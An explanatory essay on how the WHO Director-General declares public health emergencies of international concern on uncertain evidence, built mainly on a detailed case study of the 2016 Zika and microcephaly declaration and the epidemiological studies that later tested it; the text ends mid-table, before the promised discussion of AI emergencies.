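# Declaring international health emergencies on uncertain evidence: Zika, MERS and Ebola in Congo, and what they imply for AI emergencies

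## What an international health emergency is and who declares it

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal finding that an outbreak or similar event threatens other countries and may need a joint response. Only the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare one. The power comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), the rules for detecting, reporting and responding to health threats that may cross borders. WHO's member states adopted the current version in 2005. The rules bind 196 countries, according to WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*.

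The previous version, from 1969, covered a short list of named diseases. Reza Khabook recounts in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that in 2003 SARS, a new respiratory illness not on the list, spread quickly from country to country, and governments had no clear legal way to act together. The 2005 rules dropped the list. They apply to any illness that could significantly harm people, "irrespective of origin or source", so somebody has to judge each new event on its merits, often before scientists understand it. People who design alarms for AI look to this system because it gives one official the job of deciding, in public and on incomplete evidence, whether a threat to many countries calls for urgent joint action.

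### The definition

Article 1 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as "an extraordinary event" that poses "a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease" and could require "a coordinated international response".

The Regulations do not define "extraordinary". WHO's question-and-answer page *Emergencies* (2019) describes it as "serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected". An event needs to meet only one of these descriptions, so an outbreak of a familiar disease can count as extraordinary if it is serious enough.

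The part about other states concerns a risk of spread, so the disease need not have crossed a border yet. This point came into dispute in January 2020, when WHO's advisers first considered COVID-19. They knew of four cases outside mainland China, all in people who had apparently travelled from the affected region. In *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, the legal scholar Mark Eccleston-Turner (2020) rejects the argument that this was travel by infected people and not yet international spread. The wording of the IHR seems to support this view, because they define a "public health risk" as a likelihood of something that may harm people's health, and that likelihood can exist before the first case abroad.

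The most important word in the definition is "potentially", because the Director-General has to find only that an event might need a coordinated response, not that one is necessary or would work. The regulations define other terms in similar language. In the full text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), an "event" includes an occurrence that "creates a potential for disease", and a "disease" is a condition that "presents or could present significant harm". A PHEIC can therefore be a possible disease that could hurt people, could spread and could need a joint response. The definitions set no minimum number of deaths or level of probability, and they don't require a proven cause. Pedro Villarreal, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The WHO's institutional and legal role in communicable disease epidemics*, goes further and treats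 uncertainty itself as a legal argument for declaring a PHEIC.

This definition is so permissive that a great many outbreaks could meet it on a generous reading. Nobody wants that many emergencies declared, so the selection has to depend on the procedure and on the judgment of the people who run it.

### From a local report to a declaration

The process normally starts with the government of the country where the event is happening. It assesses the event using Annex 2 of the IHR, a decision chart with four questions (Hemmat and colleagues, 2025): whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. The threshold for a declaration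 is much higher, and most events that require notification never become a PHEIC.

Governments also have a motive to keep quiet, since reporting an outbreak may lead neighbouring countries to close their borders. So the IHR let WHO consider reports from other sources. WHO must then ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share the information it has with other countries.

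From here on the decision belongs to the Director-General, who under Article 12 must consider five things:

- information from the affected country
- the Annex 2 chart
- the advice of the Emergency Committee, a group of experts convened for that one event
- scientific principles and the available evidence
- the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic

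Article 12 does not assign weights to these factors. The inclusion of traffic fits the IHR's double purpose of protecting people against the spread of disease and avoiding needless disruption of travel and trade.

A Director-General who thinks a PHEIC is under way consults the affected government. If they agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee gives its view on whether the event is a PHEIC, and the Director-General then decides. The affected government can put its case to the committee, whose members should include at least one expert nominated by that government. The government cannot veto the decision or have the meeting postponed to prepare its case.

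The committee advises on whether the event is a PHEIC, what countries should do about it, and when to end the PHEIC. The Director-General picks the members, mostly from a standing roster of specialists in fields such as virology and disease control. Members are unpaid, and WHO publishes their names, their possible conflicts of interest and a statement after each meeting. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, however, WHO kept the names secret, which added to suspicion that drug companies were behind the alarm. A Council of Europe inquiry found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the lack of transparency, as Villarreal recounts.

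The committee's advice does not bind the Director-General. Still, until May 2026 every Director-General had convened the committee before declaring.

### Whether the Director-General must declare

Eccleston-Turner thinks the Director-General must declare a PHEIC whenever an event plainly meets all three parts of the definition. Article 12 provides that the Director-General "shall determine" whether an event is a PHEIC "in accordance with the criteria". On a plain reading, this means classifying the event, which is a PHEIC if it meets the criteria. On this view, WHO broke its own rules over COVID-19. The committee split evenly in a vote on 22 January 2020. On 23 January it advised against declaring, with several members saying it was too early for so "restrictive and binary" a step. The Director-General declared on 30 January, when there were 7,818 confirmed cases in 19 countries. Eccleston-Turner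 holds that the event already met the criteria on 22 January, and that whether "now" was the right time was what administrative lawyers call an irrelevant consideration.

This is a fair reading of "shall", but whether or not it is the best legal reading, the power has been discretionary in practice. "Extraordinary" and "potentially require" have no measurable boundary, so a Director-General who would rather wait can nearly always conclude in good faith that one of them is not met. Article 12 also includes considerations that are not in the definition, such as interference with traffic, which would be strange if the definition settled everything. And the Director-General makes the final determination, with no deadline for doing so.

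Committees have used their discretion. In *Declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2021), Eccleston-Turner and Clare Wenham describe them as increasingly weighing social, economic and political matters over successive outbreaks. Even if the discretion is lawful, it has a drawback, because when WHO announces that an event is not a PHEIC, an outsider cannot tell from the decision alone whether the experts thought the danger was small or thought that an alarm would do no good.

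### What a declaration changes

A declaration has little legal effect. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to governments. The Director-General can issue them only after determining that there is a PHEIC, according to a briefing from the American Society of International Law, ASIL (2024). The advice can range from no special measures to screening travellers, quarantining them or refusing them entry. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, so the committee meets again at least that often. A declaration is also one of the events that allow WHO to share widely what a government has reported to it in confidence.

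A PHEIC creates few new legal duties for governments, and those are weak. Whether or not there is a PHEIC, governments must report outbreaks, and they may go further than WHO advises if they have scientific grounds and tell WHO within 48 hours about measures that seriously disrupt traffic. The new duties come from amendments adopted in 2024. Once there is a PHEIC, WHO must help countries obtain vaccines, tests and treatments. Governments that accepted the amendments undertake to assist if WHO or another country asks, as far as their own laws and resources allow. For instance, they may encourage manufacturers to make such products available fairly, or disclose relevant terms of their research agreements.

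A declaration also does not release any money automatically. It may lead donors to give more, as Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak in DRC declared a public health emergency of international concern* suggested in 2019, but it may not. In early July 2026, about six weeks after that year's Ebola declaration, Khabook described persistent shortfalls in the field, at a time when the United States had withdrawn its funding and other large donors had reduced theirs.

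A declaration otherwise works by drawing attention, which is unreliable. After the COVID-19 declaration, many countries seemed to take the outbreak seriously only on 11 March 2020, when the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called it a pandemic (Malay Mail, 2022). That word had no legal force under the IHR at the time. It probably gets too much credit, since the situation had become far worse in the six weeks since the declaration, but the declaration clearly had not been enough.

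The attention a declaration draws can also backfire. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop found that close to a quarter of states imposed travel or trade barriers against WHO's advice during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and again during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Worsnop argues that the declaration itself provokes some governments to overreact. The share of states imposing barriers can't establish this, because frightened governments might have imposed them at the first news of Ebola anyway. Worsnop's data from 2014 do support the argument, though they come from a single outbreak of an especially feared disease.

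A declaration has no binding force internationally, but it can help a government justify domestic measures such as closing schools. During COVID-19, according to Khabook, governments routinely cited the PHEIC in executive decrees, and courts considered it when they ruled on whether restrictions were lawful.

### False alarms, missed alarms and how to judge them

A false alarm is a declaration for a threat that turns out not to exist, or to be too small to have needed one. A missed alarm is a late declaration, or none at all, for a threat that turns out to have needed one.

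Within about five years, critics accused WHO of both overreacting and acting too late. In 2009 it declared a PHEIC over H1N1 influenza and later raised its pandemic alert to the highest level, and governments of less affected countries complained of an overreaction that had enriched the drug industry. In March 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that Ebola was out of control in Guinea. WHO declared a PHEIC on 8 August, and critics said it had waited too long. Villarreal writes that many people believe an earlier declaration would have brought help sooner, but that this is difficult to demonstrate.

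Both terms describe how things turned out, which the Director-General cannot know when making the decision. A decision can therefore be judged by whether it was reasonable given what the decision-makers knew or could have found out at the time, and separately by whether later events showed it to be right.

Sensible declarations turn out to be false alarms more often than one might expect. Suppose five outbreaks each have a one in five chance of turning into a disaster, and an early joint response costs little compared with the disaster it could prevent. Declaring is the sensible choice all five times, even though on average four of the five declarations will be false alarms. Until a disaster comes, a Director-General who declares every time will look jumpy compared with one who never does.

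Another problem with judging by outcomes is that a declaration may change the outcome. If an outbreak fades after a declaration, it may never have been dangerous, or the response may have stopped it, and the final number of cases can't show which. Judging by the evidence available at the time avoids this problem but requires a good record of what the experts knew and how they reasoned, and the committee's public statements are brief. Anyone reconstructing the decision later also knows how the outbreak ended, which makes the warnings look clearer.

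Outcomes still matter when judging a long run of decisions. If nineteen out of twenty alarms came to nothing, we would suspect that the people raising them were overestimating the danger. But WHO has declared too few emergencies since 2009 for us to learn much from its overall record, so we have to rely more on individual cases. The four cases below involve MERS, a respiratory virus that people can catch from camels; Zika, which mosquitoes carry; and two outbreaks of Ebola, which spreads through bodily fluids and kills a large share of those it infects.

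| Event | Date of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MERS | 2013–2015 | No PHEIC, after ten committee meetings |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | PHEIC |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 2018 to 17 July 2019 | No PHEIC three times, then PHEIC |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | PHEIC, before the committee met |

The 2026 emergency is still in force. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, by 17 November. A week later, Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported more than 12,000 cases and more than 5,900 deaths. The emergency is clearly not a false alarm, though a justified declaration can still come too late.

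## Stating the emergency when its cause is unproven: Zika, February 2016

On 1 February 2016 Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared a PHEIC over clusters of microcephaly in Brazil and a rise in other neurological disorders. Babies with microcephaly have abnormally small heads at birth, usually because the brain has not developed properly. Many scientists suspected Zika, a mosquito-borne virus then spreading through the Americas. Later research proved them right, but at the time nobody had shown that Zika harmed babies. The three earlier PHEICs, over H1N1 influenza, polio and Ebola, had each concerned a known virus with known effects.

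### The evidence on 1 February

Scientists had known of Zika since 1947 and thought it mild. *Zika* (Kindhauser, Allen and colleagues, 2016) lists by date what governments had reported to WHO. In 2007 the virus infected an estimated 73% of residents over three on the Pacific island of Yap, and none of them needed hospital treatment. WHO first heard of local transmission in Brazil in May 2015. On 30 October Brazil reported 54 cases of microcephaly since August, which it considered unusual. By 21 January 2016 Brazil had 3,893 suspected cases, and laboratories had found Zika in samples from six of the babies or stillbirths.

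The best laboratory evidence came on 12 January, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported on four Brazilian pregnancies. It had found genetic material from Zika in the brains of two newborns who died within a day, and in placentas from two miscarriages. All four women had had a fever and rash while pregnant. The findings made it very likely that Zika could reach a fetus, but the virus could have been present without causing the damage. David Heymann, the epidemiologist who chaired the Emergency Committee, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that such findings were "circumstantial evidence". The small number of detections was also weak evidence against Zika, because the virus was hard to test for. Two other Brazilian women had negative blood tests even though the fluid around their fetuses contained Zika.

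The other evidence came from French Polynesia, where an outbreak had ended in April 2014. Investigators reviewed the records and found at least 17 fetuses and infants with severe brain malformations. They also found 42 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that causes paralysis, usually temporary. This was 20 times the normal rate. France reported the Guillain-Barré cases five days before the committee met.

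Both findings had other possible explanations. All 42 patients also tested positive for dengue, another mosquito-borne virus. The report on malformations came a week after WHO had asked governments in the Americas to look for microcephaly, and people tend to find more cases of a birth defect when they look for it. The paralysis is harder to explain this way, since people who cannot move their legs generally end up in hospital anyway. Still, a second place had now had a Zika outbreak followed by neurological damage, so it was no longer "only Brazil", as Chan (2017) recalled in *Zika*.

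### The meeting

The committee met by teleconference for just under four hours, four days after Chan first contacted its members. They describe the meeting in *Zika virus and microcephaly* (Heymann, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016), a defence of their advice published nine days later. At the start, WHO's lawyer gave them three criteria that loosely followed the definition in the Regulations and did not mention a cause: a danger of spread to other countries, a possible need for a joint response, and consequences abroad that might call for immediate action.

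Officials from Brazil, El Salvador, France and the United States then presented what they knew. The members found the French Polynesian data on neurological disorders "robust and convincing". In an initial poll they agreed unanimously that the clusters, and their possible association with Zika, were a PHEIC.

By their own account, it became clear only in the discussion after the poll that there was no standard case definition for microcephaly, or agreed rule on which babies to count. Without one, nobody could compare Brazil's case counts with its neighbours' or with its own from earlier years. Heymann admitted in the interview that it was "not even clear whether or not there are clusters". So the committee was unsure both whether the defects had become more common and what was causing them.

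### Declaring the clusters instead of the virus

The committee's solution was to call the illnesses the emergency. WHO's statement that day (WHO, 2016) describes the PHEIC as the recent cluster of microcephaly cases and other neurologic disorders in Brazil, following a similar cluster in French Polynesia, and treats Zika as a possible explanation. *WHO Declares Public Health Emergency Over Microcephaly, Zika Suspected as Cause* (Mezher, 2016) quotes Heymann as saying that "Zika alone would not be a public health emergency of international concern".

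Heymann and colleagues write that they based their advice on "what is not known" about the clusters. They say the 2014 Ebola declaration, by contrast, rested on what scientists had learned about that virus over many years of outbreaks. McCloskey and Endericks (2017) explain in *The rise of Zika infection and microcephaly* that the Ebola declaration was mainly meant to raise resources to stop an epidemic, while the 2016 declaration was meant to get countries to find out how Zika and the birth defects were related, and to protect pregnant women in the meantime.

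With this wording, WHO would not have had to retract anything if Zika had turned out to be harmless, because there would still have been an unexplained cluster to investigate. WHO was also telling researchers to keep looking at other causes.

But "what is not known" probably understates how much the committee relied on its suspicion of Zika. Microcephaly isn't contagious, so it can threaten other countries only if its cause can spread, and the virus was the suspected cause that was visibly spreading. Pillinger points out in *WHO declared a Public Health Emergency about Zika's effects* that 25 countries had reported Zika, while only two had reported the microcephaly and three the paralysis. Neither the virus nor the birth defects met all the criteria alone, because the virus wasn't serious in itself and the birth defects, though serious, had hardly spread. Only the suspected link between them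 made a single event that did. The committee therefore didn't need proof of the link, but it did need to think the link fairly likely.

The distinction was also too subtle to last. Just over a week after the declaration, Kindhauser and colleagues, who worked at WHO, wrote that Zika had become a PHEIC. A year later, Chan recalled declaring "the Zika outbreak" an emergency. Anyone who declares an emergency over an effect should expect the public to take it as confirmation of the suspected cause.

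### What the committee recommended

The committee's two main recommendations concerned the clusters, and it described the measures against Zika as precautionary. The table lists the main items in the committee's order and shows whether each would have been worth doing if Zika had not caused the clusters.

| Recommendation | Worth doing if Zika were innocent? |
|---|---|
| Standardise and improve surveillance of microcephaly and Guillain-Barré syndrome | Yes. Nobody could otherwise tell whether either had increased |
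| Research the cause of the clusters, including causes other than Zika | Yes, and more urgently, since the real cause would still be unknown |
| Track Zika infections and develop better tests | Mainly to rule the virus out |
| Control mosquitoes and protect people from bites | Mostly. The same mosquitoes carry dengue and chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and joint pain |
| Inform women of childbearing age, and follow up pregnant women exposed to Zika | Partly. The birth records would help clear the virus, but many women would have been frightened for nothing |
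| Develop vaccines and treatments for Zika | Hardly, for so mild an illness |
| Prepare health services for more neurological disorders and birth defects | Yes, if the increase was real |
| Avoid restrictions on travel and trade | Yes |

Most of the items on the list pass this test. Those that fail are mainly slow ones, such as vaccines, which funders could have dropped once the evidence came in. Heymann and colleagues make the same argument about mosquito control, which they call good public health practice that should prevent dengue and chikungunya outbreaks anyway. That benefit mattered because Brazil had large outbreaks of both diseases at the time.

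However, the argument compares only two possibilities, that Zika caused the microcephaly and that it did not. In 2014 Brazil had started adding pyriproxyfen, a chemical that stops mosquito larvae from maturing, to water supplies. An Argentine group called Physicians in Crop-Sprayed Towns suggested that the chemical was causing the microcephaly. Brazil's government rejected the idea in February 2016, according to CIDRAP's *WHO gives overview of Zika impact; Brazil cites 300 more microcephaly cases*. *A Possible Link Between Pyriproxyfen and Microcephaly* (2016) still urged Brazil in April to suspend its use pending further investigation. If the larvicide had been the cause, treating more drinking water to fight mosquitoes would have harmed more babies.

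The larvicide theory was wrong, but it points to a condition missing from the committee's reasoning, that a precaution is safe only if it does no serious harm under any of the plausible causes. Mosquito nets and repellent would have met this condition, but chemicals in drinking water needed a separate check. WHO's statement called for aggressive measures against Zika infection partly because of "the absence of another explanation", which is weak support after only three months of looking.

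Advice to pregnant women was also harder to follow than it seems. McCloskey and Endericks note that doctors could do little more than tell women to avoid bites, delay pregnancy or stay away from affected areas, and that this was not always practical where contraception was hard to get. Pillinger criticises WHO for avoiding the subject of access to contraception, which could have reduced the number of affected babies.

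Pillinger has a more basic complaint, that WHO declared an emergency but recommended no emergency measures. Many of the recommended activities had already begun. WHO and its regional office for the Americas had issued three alerts since May 2015, and CIDRAP's *WHO issues Zika health emergency over complications* reported that as many as five studies were under way. This is a problem for the defence that the precautions were cheap and sensible, because the more ordinary the measures are, the less they need an emergency declaration to justify them.

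I think the best argument for the declaration is that some of the measures work only if many governments take them together. A case definition is of little use until countries share it, and Brazil could not order Colombia to count babies with microcephaly the same way or publish its data quickly. The declaration gave WHO a way to ask every government at once. It is hard to say how much this sped up the response, given how much was already happening.

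### Whether microcephaly had really increased

The most serious challenge to the evidence came from a report by the Latin American Collaborative Study of Congenital Malformations (ECLAMC), a registry of birth defects in the region, which Nature described in early 2016. Two ECLAMC researchers, Jorge Lopez-Camelo and Ieda Maria Orioli, argued that much of the apparent surge might come from doctors searching harder and misdiagnosing healthy babies. They calculated from past rates that Pernambuco, the state where the alarm began, should have had at most about 45 cases in 2015. It had reported 26 times as many, which they thought was too many to be credible even if Zika did cause microcephaly.

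They were right that the net was too wide. Brazil was counting any newborn with a head circumference under 32 centimetres as a suspected case, and plenty of healthy babies are that small. Victora and colleagues (2016), in *Microcephaly in Brazil*, worked out how many babies each cutoff would flag in a year if hospitals measured everyone:

| Rule for a suspected case | Babies flagged per year in Brazil |
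|---|---|
| Brazil's rule until 8 December 2015 (33 cm or less at full term) | 602,000 |
| Brazil's rule after that date (32 cm or less at full term) | 178,000 |
| The rule Victora and colleagues preferred, adjusted for sex and length of pregnancy | 63,000 |

Brazil had 4,783 suspected cases by 30 January. The rule for identifying suspected cases could flag 178,000 babies a year, so the total depended heavily on how many doctors were measuring babies' heads and was a very poor guide to how many babies were ill.

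The confirmed cases are better evidence. Brazil had finished investigating about 1,100 of the suspected cases and confirmed 404. Scans showed brain abnormalities in 387 of these, and measuring heads more closely cannot create such abnormalities. Laboratories had found Zika in 17 of the confirmed cases. Before 2015, the country had recorded fewer than 200 cases of microcephaly a year.

Even this comparison overstates the evidence for a surge, because the old figures were too low. ECLAMC put the historical average at about 2 cases per 10,000 births, or roughly 580 a year in a country with almost 2.9 million annual births. At that rate, Brazil should have expected about 340 cases in the roughly seven months the count covered, so 404 would be only slightly high. But 3,670 suspected cases were still waiting for investigation. If even one in ten of them was real, the total would be about 770, more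 than double the expected number. This is a rough estimate, since the registry and the government used different definitions, but it suggests that a real increase was likely and that its size was unknown.

Most of the specialists who spoke to Nature took roughly this position. Thomas Jaenisch, a tropical medicine specialist in Heidelberg, called ECLAMC's view "extreme". Helen Dolk, an epidemiologist who studies birth defects, thought that view possible in principle and reserved judgement. Lavinia Schüler-Faccini, president of the Brazilian Society of Genetic Medicine, was certain that cases had risen substantially, though by less than the suspected cases implied, and said doctors had begun reporting the increase before the authorities paid attention. Victora and colleagues, who include Schüler-Faccini, also accepted that cases had risen and asked agencies to stop publishing suspected cases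 and report only confirmed ones.

Later counts partly supported both sides. *Population-based surveillance for congenital zika virus syndrome* covers 11,850 suspected cases from 2015 to 2018 that had complete investigations. Investigators classed 28% as confirmed or probable and 62% as unconfirmed, so most of the suspected cases were false, as ECLAMC had expected. But the first wave of confirmed and probable cases peaked at nearly 400 in December 2015 alone, about twice what Brazil used to record in a year. In a new study, some researchers still doubted there had been an outbreak at all, according to the UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *UW study questions link between Zika, microcephaly in 2015 Brazil case* (January 2018).

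None of this was a good reason to wait in February 2016. ECLAMC's researchers said that the existing data could not establish the size of the surge, and that scientists needed to follow large groups of pregnant women to find out. The committee recommended much the same. The dispute did call for publishing more careful numbers. For example, Epatko (2016), in *WHO declares international emergency over Zika virus*, reported that health workers had confirmed the link to Zika in 270 cases, when they had confirmed only that 270 babies had microcephaly.

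### Whether any unexplained cluster would qualify

If not knowing the cause can justify declaring an emergency, WHO could declare one over almost any unusual cluster of illnesses. Villarreal (2016), in *Zika virus as a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, accepts that doing nothing until the research is finished could be tragic, but warns that attention to one health problem takes attention away from others. Heymann and colleagues do not offer a rule for which unexplained events should count as emergencies, but four features of the Zika case, used as criteria, would exclude most of them.

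First, the harm was severe. Microcephaly can mean lifelong disability, and there was no effective treatment.

Second, the suspected cause could plausibly spread a long way. Few people in the Americas had any immunity, and Chan estimated that nearly half the world's population lived in areas where the main mosquito that carries the virus could survive. Many strange clusters of disease would not meet this condition because they are confined to one factory or one water supply.

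Waiting was also unusually dangerous with Zika because, as Heymann pointed out, it takes nine months after an outbreak to see whether babies have been affected. Many of the countries with Zika had reported their first local cases only since November, so the absence of defects there was little reassurance. By the time any defects appeared, women would have been catching the virus for months, and nobody could undo the damage. Chan gave reporters a much weaker reason for acting early, which was that people would otherwise ask WHO, "why didn't you take action?" That reason is weaker because it would justify declaring an emergency over every possible threat.

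Third, apart from the exceptions above, the precautions imposed fairly little burden. The committee opposed restrictions on travel and trade, which are often the most expensive consequence of an alarm. If it had wanted to close borders, it should have demanded much stronger evidence.

Fourth, researchers could expect to find out whether Zika was the cause. The committee expected surveillance data within months but thought research into the cause would take much longer. On 19 February Bruce Aylward, WHO's head of outbreaks and emergencies, still said that certainty could take months, according to Medical Xpress' *Growing evidence linking Zika to microcephaly* (2016). The committee also had to meet again within three months, when it could change its mind.

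Only the first two features have a clear basis in the definition of a PHEIC. The definition does not include the burden of precautions or the prospects for research, so these limit the precedent only if the Director-General has discretion to consider them. If Eccleston-Turner is right that the Director-General must declare whenever an event meets the definition, then a severe cluster with a plausible way of spreading would qualify even if nobody knew how to find its cause. WHO could then have no good grounds to end the emergency, because the ignorance of the cause that justified it would remain.

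## Testing the suspected cause and ending the emergency: Zika after the declaration

WHO had declared an emergency based on a suspicion, which researchers then had to test. Opinion moved quickly, and by 31 March 2016 WHO was citing a "scientific consensus" that Zika causes microcephaly and Guillain-Barré syndrome, according to *Zika Virus Infection as a Cause of Congenital Brain Abnormalities and Guillain–Barré Syndrome* (Krauer, Riesen and colleagues, 2017). Two weeks later the CDC (2016) announced that "it is now clear" that the virus causes microcephaly, though some of the best evidence arrived only after both announcements.

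### Why timing alone proved little

Timing first raised the suspicion that Zika causes microcephaly. *New estimates of the Zika virus epidemic attack rate in Northeastern Brazil* reports that the region's wave of microcephaly followed its first wave of Zika by 23 weeks, roughly the gap one would expect if the virus does its damage early in pregnancy. Microcephaly was also more common where Zika had been reported. Krauer and colleagues cite 2.8 cases per 10,000 live births in the 15 Brazilian states that had reported Zika, and 0.6 in four states that had not.

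But closer measuring of heads, the new larvicide, or the vaccines for pregnant women that some people blamed could also have raised the count of microcephaly cases in the states with Zika. Comparing states could not separate these explanations. Researchers needed to compare babies born in the same area in the same months and see whether the ones with microcephaly were the ones Zika had infected.

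### Two studies from French Polynesia

Cauchemez, Besnard and colleagues (2016) could learn more from the timing of cases in French Polynesia, because the outbreak there was over and the medical records were good. For *Association between Zika virus and microcephaly in French Polynesia, 2013–15*, they searched 23 months of records for every fetus or newborn with an unusually small head and found eight. Five of those pregnancies had ended in medical termination, so a search of birth records alone would have missed most of the cases. Seven of the eight occurred within about four months, from March to early July 2014, around the end of the outbreak.

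Blood tests on schoolchildren showed that 66% had caught the virus. The researchers used weekly numbers of doctor visits to estimate how likely a woman at each stage of pregnancy was to have been infected in any given week. They then tested six assumptions about when in pregnancy Zika is dangerous, and a seventh that it is harmless. The assumption that it is dangerous in the first three months fitted the dates best. On that assumption, about 95 of every 10,000 women infected in those months would have a fetus or baby with microcephaly, compared with a normal rate of 2 per 10,000.

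With only eight cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 191. The calculation also used infection rates for the whole population rather than tests of the eight mothers.

A risk of about 1% is low for an infection that causes birth defects; rubella harms at least 38% of babies whose mothers catch it in the first three months of pregnancy. Zika was dangerous because it infected so many people at once. The low risk explains why scientists could think the virus mild for so long. Even a huge outbreak in a territory with 4,200 births a year produced only seven cases.

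The evidence on paralysis came from a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't, to see which group had more past exposure to the suspected cause. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome outbreak associated with Zika virus infection in French Polynesia* (Cao-Lormeau et al., 2016) compared the 42 Guillain-Barré patients with 98 people of the same age, sex and area who had come to the same hospital with other illnesses. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 93% of the patients had antibodies indicating recent Zika infection, compared with 17% of the other group.

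An odds ratio expresses that difference as one number. Among the patients, 39 had the antibodies and 3 did not, which gives odds of 13 to 1. In the comparison group, about 17 people had them and 81 did not, which gives odds of roughly 1 to 5. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 62. A ratio of 1 would mean that infection was equally common in both groups. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is usually close to the relative risk, which is how many times more likely exposed people are to get the disease than unexposed people.

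The study also addressed the doubt about dengue. Nearly all the patients had had dengue at some point, but so had 89% of the comparison group. A case-control study cannot by itself show how often the exposure leads to the disease, but Krauer and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.24 cases of Guillain-Barré per 1,000 Zika infections, or about one in 4,000.

### The verdict of spring 2016

The CDC based its announcement on *Zika Virus and Birth Defects* (Rasmussen, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016), a review by four of its scientists. They used a checklist that Thomas Shepard, a specialist in birth defects, had published in 1994. It requires proof that the exposure happened at a critical time in pregnancy and a careful description of the defect. It also requires either at least two high-quality epidemiological studies or a rare exposure followed by a rare defect, which counts as evidence because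 two rare events seldom coincide by chance.

Zika did not meet the criteria by the first route because Rasmussen and colleagues judged both epidemiological studies too small and too poorly controlled. One was the French Polynesian analysis, and the other followed pregnant women in Rio de Janeiro who had a rash. In the Rio study, ultrasound found fetal abnormalities in 12 of 42 women with Zika and in none of 16 without it, but Krauer and colleagues point out that the women with Zika had more intensive follow-up.

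The verdict therefore depended on the second route. Zika was not a rare exposure in Brazil in 2015, but it was rare among travellers. One woman spent seven days in Mexico, Guatemala and Belize in her eleventh week of pregnancy. Scans later showed severe brain damage in the fetus, and after she ended the pregnancy, researchers grew live Zika virus from the fetal brain.

The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had counted the pregnant travellers who caught Zika and had healthy babies. The physical findings are more convincing. Of 35 affected babies in a Brazilian registry, 11 had folds of excess scalp, as if the brain had stopped growing, or shrunk, after the skull and skin had formed. Doctors rarely see this in other kinds of microcephaly. In the laboratory, Zika also infected and killed the cells that develop into the brain.

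A month earlier, another group had used a different checklist and decided that the case for causation needed more evidence. Rasmussen and colleagues replied that several important studies had come out since then.

In WHO's own, broader review, Krauer and colleagues searched 1,091 records, kept 106, and asked ten questions about each of the two conditions, such as whether infection came first and whether anything else could explain the cases. For the birth defects, most of the relevant studies supported Zika as the cause on eight questions, and the other two had no relevant studies. A panel of 18 experts concluded that Zika was the most likely explanation for both conditions.

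That score makes the evidence look more solid than it was. Of the 72 items on birth defects, 31 were reports on one or more patients with no comparison group, and none was a case-control study. No study had ruled out environmental toxins. WHO was right in March, but it was relying on many weak pieces of evidence that agreed with each other.

### The case-control study in Pernambuco

The stronger test came from Recife, the capital of Pernambuco. De Araújo, Ximenes and colleagues (2017) report the final results in *Association between microcephaly, Zika virus infection, and other risk factors in Brazil*. During 2016 they enrolled 91 babies with microcephaly and 173 without it in eight public maternity hospitals, matching them by expected date of delivery and area of residence. Matching by date meant both groups were conceived at the same stage of the epidemic.

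Laboratory tests found Zika in 32 of the 91 babies with microcephaly and in none of the 173 without it. After adjustment for smoking, skin colour and one vaccine, the odds ratio was 73. The plausible range runs from 13 to infinity, because an upper limit can't be calculated when no babies in the comparison group were infected.

Only about a third of the affected babies tested positive. The researchers think this is probably because most had caught the virus many months before birth, and its traces may have gone by delivery. Some babies who tested negative did have the typical brain damage on scans.

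The study also tested rival explanations and found no link between microcephaly and either vaccines in pregnancy or the larvicide pyriproxyfen. The larvicide result is a little less secure than the Zika result because the study matched babies by area, and families in the same area may drink similarly treated water, which would hide some of the difference in exposure. But the larvicide could not explain why the virus was found in some babies with microcephaly and in none of the babies without it.

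The declaration did not prompt this study, which did the most to settle the question. Recruitment began on 15 January 2016, more than two weeks before the committee met, with money from Brazil's health ministry and WHO's regional office, among others. Heymann later said that the declaration had galvanised research, and it may have sped up later studies.

### How large the risk is

A relative risk says little about how many babies a virus will harm unless one also knows the baseline, the risk without infection. The calculation is short:

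extra cases per 10,000 births = baseline per 10,000 × (relative risk − 1)

In the largest study, *The association between Zika virus infection and microcephaly in Brazil 2015–2017*, Brady, Osgood-Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) linked records of several million births to the Zika cases reported in each mother's municipality during her pregnancy. They estimated that infection in the first six months of pregnancy carries a microcephaly risk of 40.8 cases per 10,000 births, 16.8 times the baseline. That implies a baseline of about 2.4 cases per 10,000 births, and about 38 extra cases for every 10,000 births to infected women.

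If half the pregnant women in a city catch Zika in those months, the city will see about 19 extra cases per 10,000 births, roughly eight times its usual number. If one in twenty catches it, the city will see about two extra cases per 10,000 births, which a small city might not notice.

Published estimates of relative risk vary widely. *Relative and attributable risks of neurological and perinatal adverse outcomes among children* (Fontes, Miranda-Filho and colleagues, 2025) gives the newest estimate, based on a comparison of 376 exposed and 694 unexposed pregnancies around Recife.

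| Study | Who was exposed | Risk of microcephaly compared with no infection |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchemez and colleagues | Women infected in the first three months | 53 times (plausible range 6.5 to 1,061) |
| Brady and colleagues | Women infected in the first six months | 16.8 times (3.2 to 369) |
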